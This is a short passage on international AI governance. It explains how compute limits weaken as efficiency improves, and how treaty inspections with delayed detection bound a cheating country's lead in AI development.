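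A limit on computing power would also weaken over time as developers learned to achieve the same abilities with less computing. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, after three years a country could reach the forbidden level with an eighth of the original amount. The limit would have to keep falling to cover smaller sites, which are easier to hide.

Inspections don't need to catch every violation immediately. Suppose two countries agree to develop AI at half their full speed, and inspectors would discover any cheating within three months. A cheater could gain a lead of at most six weeks of full-speed progress. A country could probably accept that risk today. It would be much less willing if AI could improve itself so quickly that a six-week lead might become permanent, so governments have good reason to set up inspections before then.
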